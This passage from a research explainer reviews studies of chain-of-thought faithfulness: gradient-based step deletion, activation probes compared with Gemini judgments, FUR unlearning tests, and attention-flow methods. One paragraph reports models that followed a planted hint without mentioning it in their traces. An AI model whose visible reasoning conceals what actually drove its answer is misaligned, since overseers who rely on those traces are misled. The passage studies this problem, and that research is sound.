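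The team studied five open-weight models on two sets of mathematics problems. They kept only correct traces for problems that the model usually failed without reasoning. They also removed every step that was enough alone to reach the answer, and discarded the trace if the remaining steps no longer led to the answer. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on the larger problem set, this check left 726 of 2,169 traces. The pen trace would fail the check because S2, S4 and S5 are each enough for the imaginary model, and removing them leaves only S1 and S3, which are not enough together.

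They cut each remaining trace at the first point where the model could answer, then deleted steps one at a time, keeping each deletion if both conditions still held. They compared three ways to order the deletions: by gradients, which measure how sensitive the probability of a later step is to small changes in an earlier one; by Gemini 2.5 Pro's assessment of the text; and at random. The gradient method left 18–31% of the steps, random order 22–33%, and Gemini 31–43%. Gradients beat random order in nine of ten comparisons, and Gemini did worse than random in all ten.

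Nikankin and colleagues then trained a probe, a small classifier, to tell from a step's activations whether the step was in the final set or among the first that the gradient method discarded. They left out the steps in between, about 40–53% of the total, which made the task easier than classifying every step. Guessing would be right half the time. The probe was right 80–84% of the time, while Gemini reached at most 60%, even when it could read the whole trace.

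The signal is present before the model writes the later steps, because a transformer's activations at one step can't depend on text that comes after it. The signal does depend on the earlier text, since probe accuracy usually fell by 10 to 20 points when the network processed a step without the question and the preceding steps. Probes trained on labels from the random-order deletions were right 75–83% of the time, so the probe wasn't simply recovering the gradient ranking.

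The gap between the probe and Gemini exaggerates the advantage of activations over text, because the probe learned from labeled steps while Gemini received only instructions. Text classifiers trained on the same labels did better than Gemini but worse than the probe. One model's activations predicted the importance of steps in another model's trace about as well as the other model's own activations did. Much of the signal therefore seems to be available from the text to any network that processes it in enough detail, not just to the model that wrote the trace.

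The probe roughly substitutes for the list of still-relevant variables in Weiser's algorithm, and it can run while the model is still writing. Using it this way assumes that the model uses whatever the probe detects, but a network can contain information that it never uses. One way to test the assumption is to change the signal at one step and check whether the model stops building on that step.

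### Agreement with experiments on the text

The probe's labels come from deleting steps, so its accuracy measures how well it agrees with deletion. Nikankin and colleagues also altered single steps in four ways, including replacing a step's activations with averages from other contexts. Almost none of these changes affected whether the model reached the correct answer, which they attribute to redundancy in the traces. Basu and Chakraborty found the same pattern in most of their tests when they removed one sentence at a time.

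Readers are poor judges of what a model relied on, whether their judgments are checked by resampling or against signals inside the network. When 15 people rated how well 100 steps supported the model's answer, their ratings had a correlation of only 0.15 with the effect of unlearning those steps.

Tests that edit a trace's text and tests that edit the model's weights can give different results about which models have faithful traces. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) applied FUR to traces that had followed a planted hint without mentioning it. They also replaced each whole trace with three dots and checked whether the answer changed. Two Llama models generally looked more faithful under FUR than under replacement, and a Gemma model showed the reverse. The study had no irrelevant-step control for FUR, so side effects of the weight edits may explain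 part of the difference.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, trained three models to improve on one test and measured the effect on others. Training for a text test improved the unlearning score in 40 of 48 cases, though usually only slightly. Training for the unlearning score improved the text scores in 47 of 55 cases. The two kinds of test therefore seem related, but a model can improve on both even if they identify different steps.

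FUR and the probe would be difficult to compare step by step because few traces would qualify for both. FUR requires the model to give the same answer with and without a trace, while Nikankin and colleagues kept only problems that the model got right with a trace and usually got wrong without one.

The existing comparison for attention is discouraging because blocking attention agreed only weakly with resampling in Bogdan and Macar's experiments. FlowTracer's routes might agree better with resampling because they include indirect effects. To test this, one could add up the flow through each sentence of the traces that Bogdan and Macar resampled, and check whether the sentences with the most flow were those whose resampling changed the answer.
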